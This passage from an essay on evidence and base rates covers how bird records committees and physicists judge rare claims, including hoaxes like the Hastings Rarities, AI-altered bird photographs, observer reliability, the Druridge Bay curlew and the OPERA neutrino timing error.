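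Both sides were studying the same few frames, and studying them longer was unlikely to settle the disagreement. Equally poor footage of known pileated woodpeckers was more useful. In 2007 the biologist Martin Collinson compared the Arkansas clip with footage of fleeing pileated woodpeckers and found that they could look very similar. The likelihood ratio depends on how often they do. Suppose one in 20 clips of a fleeing pileated looks like the Arkansas bird, and that before anyone watched the video the odds that the bird was an ivory-bill were 1 to 10,000. The video multiplies those odds by at most 20, to 1 to 500. Some pileated woodpeckers also have abnormal white on the rear of the wing, so even a somewhat better video might have left room for doubt.

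Cornell's teams and others kept searching for several years, in Arkansas and elsewhere in the South, without getting a clear photograph. How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. If each season had an even chance of photographing any surviving bird, and the seasons were independent, five failures would divide the odds of survival by 32. The failures are weaker evidence against the 2004 sightings, because a lone bird could have died the following winter. But woodpeckers don't live for 60 years, so a bird alive in 2004 would have needed parents and grandparents that also went without a widely accepted sighting.

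People have continued to report the species. Carstens's *How Do Scientists Decide a Species Has Gone Extinct* describes a sighting in Louisiana in October 2021 by Mark Michaels, a self-taught ornithologist. Michaels took the bird for a duck until it tucked in its wings between beats, as woodpeckers do. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Scientists debate protections over endangered bird* reports that Steven Latta, who directs field research at the National Aviary in Pittsburgh, also says he has seen an ivory-bill. These observers may be right, but under the sliding scale their claims need evidence that other people can examine.

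The U.S. government has not yet decided whether to declare the woodpecker extinct. A federal review recommended doing so in 2019, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service proposed it in 2021 for the woodpecker and 22 other species, then allowed more time for comment. KUAF (2023), a public radio station in Arkansas, reported that the agency considered the possible sightings inconclusive or mistaken. Even so, the woodpecker was not among the 21 species the agency removed from the endangered list as extinct in October 2023. The agency's *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) still lists the woodpecker as endangered and schedules a final decision for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

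The agency can reject every recent sighting and keep the bird on the list without being inconsistent, because the two decisions have different consequences. Declaring the species extinct would remove its legal protection, which would be a bad mistake if a few birds survived. So the agency can reasonably ask for strong evidence before accepting either that the species survives or that it is extinct.

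### A hermit thrush in Essex

In 1994 somebody reported a hermit thrush in Essex, in south-east England. This small North American bird very rarely crosses the Atlantic, but the report included genuine photographs of one. The record was accepted and survived a review in 2002, but the photographs came from Canada, and the hoaxer confessed in 2009.

A reviewer who looked only at the plumage would have had no reason to object, however many times the file came back. Better photographs would not have helped either. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody finds and photographs a hermit thrush in Essex, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody submits a false claim with genuine photographs of the species. A claim with clear photographs is then ten times as likely to be true as fraudulent. Sharper photographs would not change those odds, because a hoaxer's would be just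 as sharp. For a rarer species that would be found and photographed in Essex only once in 100,000 years, the same rate of hoaxing would make the odds 10 to 1 that the claim is a fraud.

The sliding scale applies to provenance as well as identity, because rarer species have fewer honest records but not necessarily fewer hoaxes. A hoaxer who wants attention may well prefer a rarer bird. Evidence of provenance has to come from something other than the picture's main subject, such as a recognisable background, the other frames on the film or somebody else who went to look.

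Nobody knows how common such hoaxes are, because successful ones go uncounted. In *What the eye doesn't see*, Harrop, Collinson and Melling (2012) reviewed known and suspected cases, mostly British, and concluded that fraud has been uncommon in ornithology but has occurred more or less throughout its history, and that small-scale fraud probably continues. In their view, this affects how much proof a committee should require. Even a low rate of fraud matters for the rarest birds, as the Essex example shows, but for routine records it hardly justifies the offence a reviewer would cause by asking.

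### The Hastings Rarities

Between 1892 and 1930, collectors and ornithologists published hundreds of records of rare birds from around Hastings, on the south coast of England. Most were specimens, so anyone could check the species. Many of them had passed through the shop of George Bristow, a taxidermist in St Leonards-on-Sea. Skeptics suspected that someone had imported dead birds from abroad and sold them as local ones, for which collectors of British birds would pay more.

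In August 1962 the journal *British Birds* published a statistical examination of the Hastings records by John Nelder, a leading statistician and keen birdwatcher. Nelder couldn't test whether any particular bird had died in Sussex, so he compared the Hastings records as a group with records from the rest of Sussex and Kent in the same years, and with records from all these areas in a later period. The Hastings area was a circle of 20 miles around the town's pier. He sorted the species into classes by how many English records each had, from exceedingly rare to rare.

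Hastings had keen collectors, so more rarities than usual would not have been damning. It was more suspicious that Hastings in the suspect years had far too many of the rarest birds compared with the less rare ones, while the mix was fairly consistent in the other areas and periods. Nelder used chi-squared tests, which measure how far counts depart from what one would expect if the proportions were the same everywhere. In an invented example, a fifth of the records elsewhere are of exceedingly rare species, so 100 Hastings records should include about 20. If they include 60, the statistic is (60 − 20)²/20 + (40 − 80)²/80 = 100. A value that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion trials.

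A second paper, by Max Nicholson and James Ferguson-Lees, applied the result to the records. It listed 542 specimens and 53 sightings for deletion, and 29 species or subspecies came off the British List. Accounts often give the number of deleted records as about 550 rather than 595. Double counting may explain part of the difference, because 32 of the birds sighted turned up dead the same day or soon afterwards and generally appear twice in the paper's list.

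Morris (2021), in *A reassessment of issues surrounding the Hastings Rarities*, accepts that the pattern was improbable but disputes that it proves fraud. A chi-squared test can rule out chance, but fraud is only one of the possible remaining explanations. Hastings had good habitat, a long-established taxidermist with a network of local shooters, and several collectors competing to publish. Morris argues that no other part of Kent or Sussex had all three at once.

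These advantages would explain the large number of records more easily than the strange mix of them. Morris replies that Nelder counted published records, not birds. A storm petrel on the beach at Hastings was hardly worth a note in a journal, while one found inland at Tunbridge Wells probably was. If local authors stopped reporting the less rare birds, the rarest would make up too much of what remained. This could well have happened to some extent, but it is harder to say whether it was enough to explain the mix. Nobody can now rework the comparison in detail. Nelder planned to deposit the underlying data at an institute in Oxford, but recent searches there did not find it. The case against the birds' provenance therefore has incomplete records too, which can happen to any computational result.

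Morris also points out that the fraud would have required someone to supply fresh foreign birds for about 30 years, without modern deep freezers, and keep it secret. About a fifth of the records (118) date from the First World War, when German submarines were sinking ships around Britain. London's Leadenhall Market was a likely source of foreign birds, but the European meat passing through it fell by 97% during the war. Local ornithologists had examined 283 of the 542 specimens fresh or newly mounted, looking for signs such as fresh blood and sunken eyes. This was a real check on provenance, since a bird that had spent a week on ice should have looked and smelled different. But two men did 186 of the inspections, which Morris finds concerning, so the check was less independent than it would have been with the work spread among more people.

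The evidence for a financial motive is mixed. Newspapers in 1962 quoted Nicholson as saying that a rare bird could fetch £25 or £30. But the collector J. B. Nichols, who wrote prices on the labels in a simple code, paid an average of £2 11s 6d for 42 of the Hastings birds. Morris uses this to show that talk of huge profits was wrong. Nichols paid other taxidermists even less, however, an average of 9s 9d for birds not on the Hastings list. The Hastings birds cost more than five times as much, perhaps just because they were rarer, so a motive for fraud remains even if the sums were modest.

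Later sightings don't settle whether the specimens were genuine either. About 70% of the disputed species have since turned up in Kent or Sussex, which makes the old records more plausible than they looked in 1962. But a sensible fraudster would have chosen species that might plausibly reach England, so we would expect many of them to turn up even if the specimens were fraudulent.

In 1969 Nicholson, Ferguson-Lees and Nelder conceded that about 250 of the records were statistically likely to be genuine. That is 46% of the 542 specimens. If nothing else distinguishes one bird from another, each has a 46% chance of being genuine, even those that in fact were. Keeping all the records would retain about 292 false ones, and deleting them all would lose about 250 genuine ones. Statistics can show that a batch contains false records, and roughly how many, without showing which ones they are.

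Deleting the whole batch was reasonable under the acceptance rule in the first section, because the odds on each bird were a little worse than even and a lost species could return to the British List with the next good record, as most of the 29 have. The same rule doesn't justify calling Bristow a fraud. That accusation requires much more than even odds, and the list recorded only 209 of the 542 specimens as having gone to him. Morris would leave both the records and the alleged fraud "unproven", while admitting that some of Nelder's patterns are troubling.

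To do better, someone would have to examine the birds one at a time. An editor's comment in the journal that published Morris recommended this, although it also described the paper as a work of advocacy. The comment cited the collection of Richard Meinertzhagen, another case of suspected large-scale fraud, in which researchers have judged some specimens almost certainly valid and others almost certainly fraudulent, with some still in doubt. The same problem would arise if an AI research system's results were too good as a group. Their distribution could justify suspending them all, but finding the false ones would require checking the file on each result.

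### Photographs that AI has altered

Until recently, a hoaxer needed a real hermit thrush or a real dead bird from somewhere. Image generators have removed this requirement. They can also mislead honest photographers, because using one to improve a picture can change the bird into a different one.

Menzie (2024), in *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, used a few tests in Photoshop to show how this happens. When asked to remove a rock that hid the lower half of a black redstart, the software filled in the missing part with the wrong feathers under the tail. It also added a chick, which was not part of the request. Menzie then cropped the wingtip off a photograph of a European honey-buzzard and had the software restore it. One of the three versions had an extra long feather at the tip, which made the wing resemble a crested honey-buzzard's. At the time, the software couldn't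 produce a convincing sharp-tailed sandpiper at a named English nature reserve.

By 2026 a general chatbot could turn a photograph of one species into a picture of another. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues published a commentary on the problem in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July. They gave Google's Gemini 3 a photograph of an epaulet oriole, a South American bird, and asked it to "make this look better". It returned an image of a bird almost identical to a red-winged blackbird, a North American species. This had already happened by accident, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. A photographer in central Brazil had asked an AI tool to improve a picture of the oriole, and the result went online as a red-winged blackbird far outside its range. Ryan, in *The Creatures Born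 From Code*, reports that iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife records, has since hidden the image.

A real person took this photograph in Brazil on the date given and had no wish to deceive, so its provenance was good in the everyday sense. It failed as evidence because of what happened to it afterwards, which is why provenance has to include handling as well as place and date. An observer's honesty offers little protection against this, since the observer may not know that anything has changed.

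Some pictures of birds are entirely invented. In November 2025 a Scottish birding site received a picture of a willow tit at a feeder, in a part of the country where the species is extremely rare. Lees recognised the picture as a fake because the bird's feet and beak were deformed. Such checks will work less well as image generators improve.

It is unclear how common such images are. The Irish Examiner reports that users have flagged 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, about one in 436,000. This counts only the images people noticed, and some alterations are hard to see. Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to rare birds. Most altered pictures of common birds don't harm records, but an alteration that produces what looks like a bird outside its range creates the kind of claim a committee has to judge.

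eBird and the Macaulay Library, its archive of photographs and recordings, prohibit AI-generated images and AI "enhancement". Photographers may crop, adjust the exposure and colour, and sharpen moderately, but they may not remove a branch that hides part of the bird. The two organisations prefer a blurred original to a clear reconstruction, and recommend a written description or field sketch if the observer got no photograph. Curators label excessively edited real images "Over-edited" and leave them public. They label largely AI-made images "Artificial" and hide them from everyone except the contributor and staff. A rarity record supported by a generated image counts as falsified.

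One of the policy's examples shows how hard this is to enforce. An AI tool "enhanced" a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow by removing the food from its bill, generating a new lower bill and adding a dark stripe that the species doesn't have. According to the policy, curators could find such changes very hard to detect. Mistakes could also spread to birdwatchers' identifications, because Cornell uses the archive to train its bird identification app, Merlin.

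### What a signed photograph can show

Under its policy, eBird asks photographers to preserve their metadata, the information a camera writes into the file, such as the time, the settings and sometimes the location. eBird may need the metadata in future to verify images. Ordinary metadata is weak evidence against deliberate fraud because free software can rewrite it. It is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a wrong date.

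Some newer cameras and phones can sign their files. The device computes a short digital fingerprint from the image and its metadata, and signs it with a secret key stored inside. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a single pixel or the recorded time has changed. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, editing software can add a signed entry describing what it did, so a cropped picture can keep a record of its history.

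A valid signature is good evidence that the file hasn't changed since the device saved it. A reviewer could detect the changes to the Brazilian oriole photograph by comparing the improved version with a signed original. The signature doesn't show that the clock was right or the location signal genuine. It also doesn't show that the camera was pointing at a live bird, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. Some phones use AI to sharpen distant subjects before saving the picture, and the signature then covers the invented detail too. The keys and software can also fail. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a user showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it hadn't taken.

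A signature's value also depends on how many honest people use one. Suppose 5% of honest rarity photographs carry a valid signature and only 0.1% of fraudulent ones do. A signature then multiplies the odds of honesty by 50, but its absence lowers them by only about 5%, because most honest photographs lack one too. A hoaxer like the one in Essex could send an unsigned picture and attract no suspicion. If 95% of honest photographs were signed, a missing signature would cut the odds of honesty by a factor of 20.

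## How much should an observer's track record and a second witness count?

A camera's signature can show that a photograph is unaltered, but many bird records come without a photograph. The reviewer has only a written description and must decide how far to trust its writer. It helps to know how reliable the writer has been and whether anyone else saw the bird.

Committees disagree about whether an observer's reputation should count. In California, each committee member sets their own criteria. The county committee in Cambridgeshire, in eastern England, treats experience and reliability as one factor, but however good the observer's reputation, the description must persuade someone who does not know them that the claim is far more likely to be right than wrong. Members should not assume anything the description leaves out. In Northern Ireland, the NIRBC says that its decisions are not an assessment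 of the observer, but that the observer's experience of the species and its lookalikes sometimes informs those decisions.

These policies are probably more alike in practice than they sound. A description is testimony, and "the legs were yellow" is stronger evidence from somebody who always checks leg colour than from somebody who looked it up afterwards. A reviewer who knows nothing about the writer has to assume an average observer. That is fair to newcomers, but it ignores what the committee may know about unusually careful or careless observers.

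Sometimes the observer's experience is most of the evidence. The British Birds Rarities Committee tells observers in *Submit a sighting* that they do not need a photograph. For birds identified mainly by call, the committee wants a view good enough to identify the bird's family, and a description of at least three calls from someone who already knows the species. If nobody records a rare bird's song, the observers' previous experience becomes "of particular importance".

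### What a track record measures

An observer's error rate enters Bayes' rule through the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer recognises 90% of the birds of a rare species and mistakes one in 100 lookalikes for it. Their report of the species has a likelihood ratio of 90. If they mistake only one in 1,000 lookalikes, the ratio is 900. The report is then ten times as strong as evidence, even though the observer's accuracy on lookalikes has risen only from 99% to 99.9%.

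It is hard to show that anyone's error rate is so low. As a rule of thumb, if someone has made n checked identifications without a mistake, their true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which is 1% after 300 identifications. To support a ratio of 900 from the track record alone, the observer would need about 3,000 checked identifications of the relevant lookalike, all correct.

An observer's track record on more common species is a poor guide to their reports of rarer ones. Suppose 19 out of 20 of an observer's reports of a scarce species are right, and they now report a species that occurs a hundredth as often. Its lookalike is as common as the first species' lookalike, and the observer makes the same mistake at the same rate. As with the fishers and martens, true reports become rarer while false ones stay as frequent, so the odds that a report is right drop from 19:1 to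 0.19:1. The new report has a 16% chance of being right, although the observer is as skilled as before. An AI research system's record on routine problems would have the same limitation.

The error rate may also change with the species. Bouillard, White and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, tested this with an online quiz. They showed 2,697 people four pictures of each of six common British birds and asked them to type in the names. Participants failed to identify blue tits 9% of the time and starlings 44% of the time. They also rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). Novices named 35% of the pictures correctly and experts 95%.

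The quiz's title described the birds as common, but 113 people (4.2%) named at least one as a species that is rare in Britain or has never occurred there in the wild. Their suggestions included the red-flanked bluetail and the Scottish crossbill, which nobody can identify by sight alone. These people rated their expertise higher than the others did and were more likely to have used a field guide or website. People with a bird-ringing licence or similar credentials were no more likely than others to make this mistake.

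It is unclear how much more likely the experts were to name a rarity. The coefficients that Bouillard and colleagues printed imply that most of the 433 self-rated experts did so, which is impossible if only 113 people did in total. If two of the labels were accidentally switched, each step up the five-point scale raised the odds by about half, which would fit the totals much better.

A novice who has never heard of a red-flanked bluetail is unlikely to mistake a robin for one. The quiz also had no pictures of real rarities, so it measured how often people reported rarities falsely, but not how often they recognised real ones. Suppose an expert would recognise 80% of real bluetails and misreport one robin in 500 as a bluetail, while a novice would recognise 1% of bluetails and misreport one robin in 2,000. The expert would misreport robins four times as often, but the expert's report would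 have a likelihood ratio of 400, compared with 20 for the novice's. Experts' false reports are a good reason to check their claims, but not to trust a novice's claims more.

Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*. They played volunteers the calls of rare and common species that sound alike. More skilled volunteers made fewer false reports overall, but experts were more likely to report a rare species falsely than a common one, while moderately skilled volunteers did the opposite. A reward for detecting rare species made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people make these mistakes because they want to find something special.

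Farmer and colleagues also asked the volunteers whether they thought their data were free of errors. Experts were more confident, but on average 73% of beliefs that the data were error-free were wrong, and this figure varied little with skill. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to an observer's stated certainty. The observer's skill is more informative, provided someone has tested it on similar birds.

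### The dispute over lone observers

When only one person saw a bird, nobody else can confirm that it was there. The BBRC said in 1998 that some people are more likely to find rare birds alone because of where they live and whom they know, but that it was still "very cautious about observers with a high proportion of single-observer records". It watched for patterns and regularly reviewed those observers' earlier records.

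The policy led to a public argument in *Birdwatch* magazine in 2005. Ian Wallace, who had chaired the committee in the 1970s, believed that it kept a blacklist of people whose records it rejected automatically unless another observer corroborated them. He named two people, both living in remote parts of northern Scotland. One of them, Alan Vittery, had earlier asked the committee to explain its rejections. He wrote that it had refused to consider any of his single-observer records without a photograph, and that other countries' committees did not behave like this.

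Two former members of the committee also disagreed about lone observers. Ken Shaw said that the committee would not accept a species new to Britain from a lone observer without a photograph, however good the observer's track record. Graham Bell replied that the committee's suspicions were unfounded, because competent observers do not lose their abilities when they move to an area with few other birdwatchers.

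The committee declined Vittery's invitation to answer in public, so the evidence for a blacklist comes from the committee's critics. It may have had a good reason to stay silent, since it could hardly explain why it doubted a named person without damaging that person's reputation. But an observer can't answer a doubt without knowing the reasons for it.

Bell's argument deals with competence, but a committee also has to consider whether someone is inventing records. Where the observer lives affects how suspicious a long run of lone sightings is. Suppose 80% of people who invent records have mostly single-observer records, compared with 10% of honest birdwatchers nationwide. The pattern then multiplies the odds of invention by 8. But if 70% of honest birdwatchers in remote places also have mostly single-observer records, the ratio for someone who lives there is 80 divided by 70, or about 1.1,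 and the pattern is almost no evidence of invention. The committee should compare the observer with other people who watch similar places, though there may be very few of them.

Checking how often other people find the same observer's birds would be more informative. Suppose an observer has reported 15 rarities of kinds that usually stay for days, that somebody searched for each one, and that such searches normally succeed 40% of the time. If the observer is honest and competent, the chance that all 15 searches fail is 0.6¹⁵, or about 1 in 2,000. Fifteen failures would therefore justify suspicion, but like the statistics on the Hastings Rarities, they would not show which records were false. If other people regularly find an observer's birds, that is some reason to trust the observer's reports of birds that nobody else saw.

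Asking for a photograph is a sensible precaution against honest mistakes, because other people can identify the bird from it. It is weaker against fraud. The Essex hermit thrush came with genuine photographs, so it would have passed this rule. An independent second witness would help against both, but someone watching an empty coast can carry a camera much more easily than find a companion.

A rule that applies to named individuals causes offence, and Vittery argued that the BBRC's approach also distorted the statistics on rare birds. If the committee rejects genuine records from remote places, its published figures will understate how often rarities occur there. Reviewers who use those figures as a base rate will then be too sceptical of later claims from the same place. Shaw's version of the rule is easier to defend because it applies to everyone, and only to claims whose prior odds are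 very low whoever makes them.

### When a second witness helps

Suppose the prior odds that a particular bird is present are 1 to 1,000. A witness always reports the bird if it is there and wrongly reports it one time in 50 if it isn't, so the witness's likelihood ratio is 50. One report raises the odds to 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%. If a second, equally reliable witness also reports the bird, and the two make errors independently, the odds become 2,500 to 1,000, or about 71%.

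People who stand side by side rarely judge independently. The first person names the bird, and the second raises their binoculars expecting to see it. Suppose that when the claim is false there is a 50% chance that the second witness merely follows the first, and that otherwise they judge for themselves. The chance that they wrongly agree is then

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.51

The second witness's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.51, or slightly less than 2. The two reports together have a ratio of about 98, which makes the odds 98 to 1,000 and the probability 9%. The probability is now this low even though two people still say they saw the bird.

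| Chance that the second witness follows the first when the claim is false | Second witness's likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 71% |
| 1% | 34 | 63% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 30% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 9% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% |

If f is the chance that the second witness simply follows the first, the second witness's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/f. When f is 50%, even a witness who makes no mistakes of their own can at most double the odds. Making the second witness more independent is therefore usually better than finding a more skilled one. The first observer could ask "what do you make of that?" without suggesting a name, and both could write their notes before discussing what they saw.

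A larger group of witnesses can be convincing or add almost nothing, depending on how likely its members are to share the same mistake. If ten more people arrive after the first witness and each independently has a 50% chance of repeating that witness's mistake, each one almost doubles the odds that the claim is true, and together they raise its probability to about 98%. But if there is a 50% chance that the whole group repeats the mistake together, even a hundred more people can raise the probability only to about 9%. So a reviewer needs to ask what could have misled all the witnesses at once.

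### The Druridge Bay curlew

On 4 May 1998, a birdwatcher at Druridge Bay in Northumberland, north-east England, reported a whimbrel, a smaller relative of the common Eurasian curlew. Tim Cleeves was unsure of the identification and asked other local birdwatchers to come and look. Six people watched the bird until almost nine that evening. Cleeves and most of the others who saw it came to believe that it was a young slender-billed curlew, one of the rarest birds in the world. The last undisputed record with photographs was from Morocco in 1995.

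The bird stayed until 7 May, which gave many more people time to see it. They took some distant photographs and three videos. Few lone observers could match this evidence. The witnesses agreed that the bird was small and slim, with a short, thin bill, white underwings and rows of black spots on white flanks.

The first few observers were also fairly independent of the original report, because it had named a different species. Later arrivals were less independent, because the news services had already broadcast the possible identification. Some birdwatchers decided not to travel because the identification was uncertain, so the crowd at Druridge Bay probably included a smaller proportion of sceptics than the birdwatching public did.

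Chris Heard, who had seen the slender-billed curlews in Morocco, was the main critic in print. Heard thought the Druridge bird's bill was too straight and its head the wrong shape, and that it lacked the species' dark-capped look. Heard also pointed out that some Eurasian curlews have short bills, and that they can have spotted flanks and white underwings. Supporters replied that bill shape probably varies in slender-billed curlews too, and that the head had looked right at times. These answers were reasonable, but they also weakened the case, because if slender-billed curlews vary that much, it is harder to use any of these features to tell them from an unusual Eurasian curlew.

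In January 2002, the BBRC and the BOURC announced that they had accepted the Druridge bird as Britain's first slender-billed curlew. In October 2004, another small curlew was seen at Minsmere in Suffolk. Didier Vangeluwe, who had co-written the BBRC's published analysis of the Druridge bird, travelled from Belgium to see it and thought it was also a slender-billed curlew. By the time it left, most observers had decided it was a young Eurasian curlew. That reopened the argument about the Druridge bird, because it suggested that ordinary curlews could fool experienced people.

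The BOURC removed the species from the British List in December 2013. The British Ornithologists' Union, in *Changes to the British List (Dec 13)* (2013), said that the identification was "no longer considered as proven". The bird had features that experts would once have thought diagnostic, but neither committee was now convinced that the identification was secure enough to be the only British record of a probably extinct species. Both committees had been divided. *The review of the record of Slender-billed Curlew at Druridge Bay, Northumberland* (Collinson, Rowlands and colleagues, 2014) presented the full reassessment the following July, including the bird's size, the pattern under its outer wing feathers and the feathering on its upper legs. Jimmy Steele, one of the review's co-authors, had also co-written the 2002 analysis with Vangeluwe.

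The crowd could not settle the bird's identity, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose British birdwatchers look closely at 100,000 curlews, with a 1 in 100 chance that one of them is a slender-billed curlew. If only one Eurasian curlew in 100 million looks like the Druridge bird, they should expect 0.001 lookalikes, and the odds are 10 to 1 that a bird like this is a slender-billed curlew. If one in 100,000 does, they should expect one lookalike, and the odds are 100 to 1 against. Adding witnesses doesn't change these odds, because the witnesses could confirm what the bird looked like but all relied on the same published knowledge about which species could look like that.

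The prior odds had also fallen since 1998. A bird in its first summer would have hatched in 1997, so at least one pair must have bred that year. Each year without another undisputed sighting of a slender-billed curlew made this harder to believe.

The second committee added little protection in this case either, since it had the same photographs, videos and literature as the first. A second committee can sometimes do better. The BBRC accepted the Trindade petrel after two long rounds of voting, according to the British Birds Rarities Committee's *Report on rare birds in Great Britain in 2023*, but the BOURC then found the record not proven.

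The Druridge record is not a confirmed false positive, because the committees withdrew their acceptance without establishing that the bird was something else.

### The Chalice petrel

Reviewers can follow one another too. In 1988, observers at sea off south-west England photographed a storm petrel with a dark rump, which became known as the "Chalice petrel". They believed it was a Matsudaira's storm petrel, a Pacific species. The BBRC, then advised by a panel of seabird specialists, eventually rejected the record because it could not rule out similar species.

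In 2004, Martin Garner and Killian Mullarney argued in *British Birds* that the evidence pointed to the Chalice bird being a Swinhoe's storm petrel. Swinhoe's was the only dark-rumped storm petrel otherwise recorded in the North Atlantic, and its discovery there was still fairly recent when the committee considered the Chalice bird. Garner and Mullarney thought this should have prompted a critical reappraisal, and that the specialist panel had got its assessment wrong. In their view, one expert's opinion had influenced the committee too much.

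This account comes from critics, but the danger they describe is real, and it can cause false negatives as well as false positives. In the earlier model of California's rule, only about one sound record in 30,000 fails outright in the first round. If eight of the nine members copy one expert who accepts 95% of sound records, one in 20 fails. The file would still contain nine votes, which a later reader could easily mistake for nine independent opinions.

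Most members cannot know every group of birds well, so ignoring specialists would be foolish. But it matters whether the other members can check what the specialist tells them. The other California members could test Peter Pyle's advice on flycatchers against the photographs, but they could not have tested a bare statement that the bird "looks wrong". Members could also vote before they hear from the specialist, so that later readers could at least see how many had changed their minds.

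Even if Garner and Mullarney are right, the committee was not entirely wrong. The observers had claimed a Matsudaira's storm petrel, and by the critics' own account the bird was not one.

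## How do other scientific bodies decide that a discovery has been made?

Records committees vote on claims because nobody can calculate how often a mistaken observer would submit equally good evidence. Particle physicists can often calculate the probability that chance alone would produce their data, and they use it to decide when to announce a discovery. Expert panels judge claims about new chemical elements and weather records. Scientists who look for signs of life have only a proposed scale for reporting how strong their evidence is.

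### Particle physics and five sigma

Physicists usually find a new particle as a bump in a graph, an excess of events at one mass above the smooth background that known processes produce. The background also fluctuates, so some bumps are accidents. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what the background alone would be expected to give. At five sigma, the probability that chance would produce an excess at least that large is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. (This is not the probability that the claim is false, which also depends on the prior odds.)

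The team that ran the experiment claims the discovery, without a committee's ruling, and journals enforce the 5 sigma convention. According to *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013), journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" in a title or abstract if the result is below 5 sigma.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the five-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey in which the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld tried to explain why so many reported particles had failed to reappear. Rosenfeld estimated that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. By chance alone, hundreds of these would reach three sigma and several would reach four, but only about one every 35 years would reach five. The threshold was thus a rough correction for the many tests performed across the whole field.

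Physicists could not rely on looking at the graphs more carefully. A program called GAME mixed an experimenter's real graph with a hundred others simulated without a particle. The first person to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

Physicists also considered how much harm a mistake would do. If they accept a particle that doesn't exist, they may reorganise years of work around it. They require only 95% confidence, or 1.645 sigma, to rule out a particle at a given mass, because somebody can still find it later. This is the acceptance rule from the first section, applied to two decisions where a mistake does different amounts of harm.

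Five sigma and a likelihood ratio are different measures, and Lyons gives an example in which they support opposite conclusions. Suppose an experiment should record 1 event if there is only background and 10 if a new particle exists, and it records 10. That is 5.2 sigma, and the data are about 1.2 million times more probable if the particle exists. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the expected numbers become 10 and 100. Suppose it then records 31 events. That is 5.3 sigma, but the data are about 120 million times more probable if the particle does not exist. Thirty-one events are too many for the background and far too few for the particle, so the most likely explanation is something that neither hypothesis includes.

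Lyons would prefer a threshold that varies with the claim. To start a discussion, he suggested three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, five for the Higgs boson and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported on neutrinos that had travelled 730 km through rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They seemed to have arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The abstract of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. (A systematic error is a fault in the equipment or method that shifts every measurement the same way, so more data doesn't average it out.) Together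 they come to about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma.

The result had passed the threshold, but the team did not claim a discovery. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that they had searched for a fault for months and now invited other physicists to look for one and to make independent measurements. In November, OPERA repeated the test with pulses only three nanoseconds long, which showed much more precisely when each neutrino had set out. The team measured about 20 neutrinos and got the same result. The repeat ruled out one possible error but relied on the same clock.

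In a corrected version of the 2011 paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues explain that the problem was the clock, which took its time from a GPS signal sent to the detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The cable had not been connected properly, so too little light reached the receiver and the electronics responded late. This made the neutrinos' flight appear about 73 nanoseconds too short. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds.

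To find out when the cable had come loose, physicists used cosmic-ray particles that passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clocks jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all the data behind the claim.

A higher threshold would not have helped much. With unlimited data, the statistical uncertainty would have vanished and the false result would have risen to 8.2 sigma (60.7 divided by 7.4), enough to pass even Lyons's threshold for faster-than-light neutrinos. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that a systematic error nobody has allowed for can produce a false discovery at any significance. A five-sigma result only makes chance an implausible explanation.

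The five-sigma threshold also leaves some margin for systematic errors that physicists know about but underestimate. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this "crude protection". The margin is small, because if systematic uncertainty dominates and is twice the stated size, a five-sigma result is really only 2.5 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 160 tries rather than once in 3.5 million.

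Lyons describes a better test, suggested by the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how large the systematic uncertainty would have to be to reduce a result to five sigma, and then judge whether an uncertainty that large is plausible. By this test OPERA's six-sigma result was fragile from the start, because it would have dropped to five sigma if the systematic uncertainty were 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4, in a flight of about 2.4 million nanoseconds.

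Experiments with independent clocks resolved the matter. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had recorded seven neutrinos from the same beam, all consistent with the speed of light. These were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos, whose timing all depended on one cable. By June 2012, four experiments at the laboratory, including OPERA, had found that neutrino speeds were consistent with the speed of light.

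### When software runs the analysis

Physicists now use machine learning at every stage of this work, and agents built on language models have begun to write and run analyses. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) discusses what these analyses should have to show. The review is part of VERaiPHY, a series that aims to set standards for machine learning in physics.

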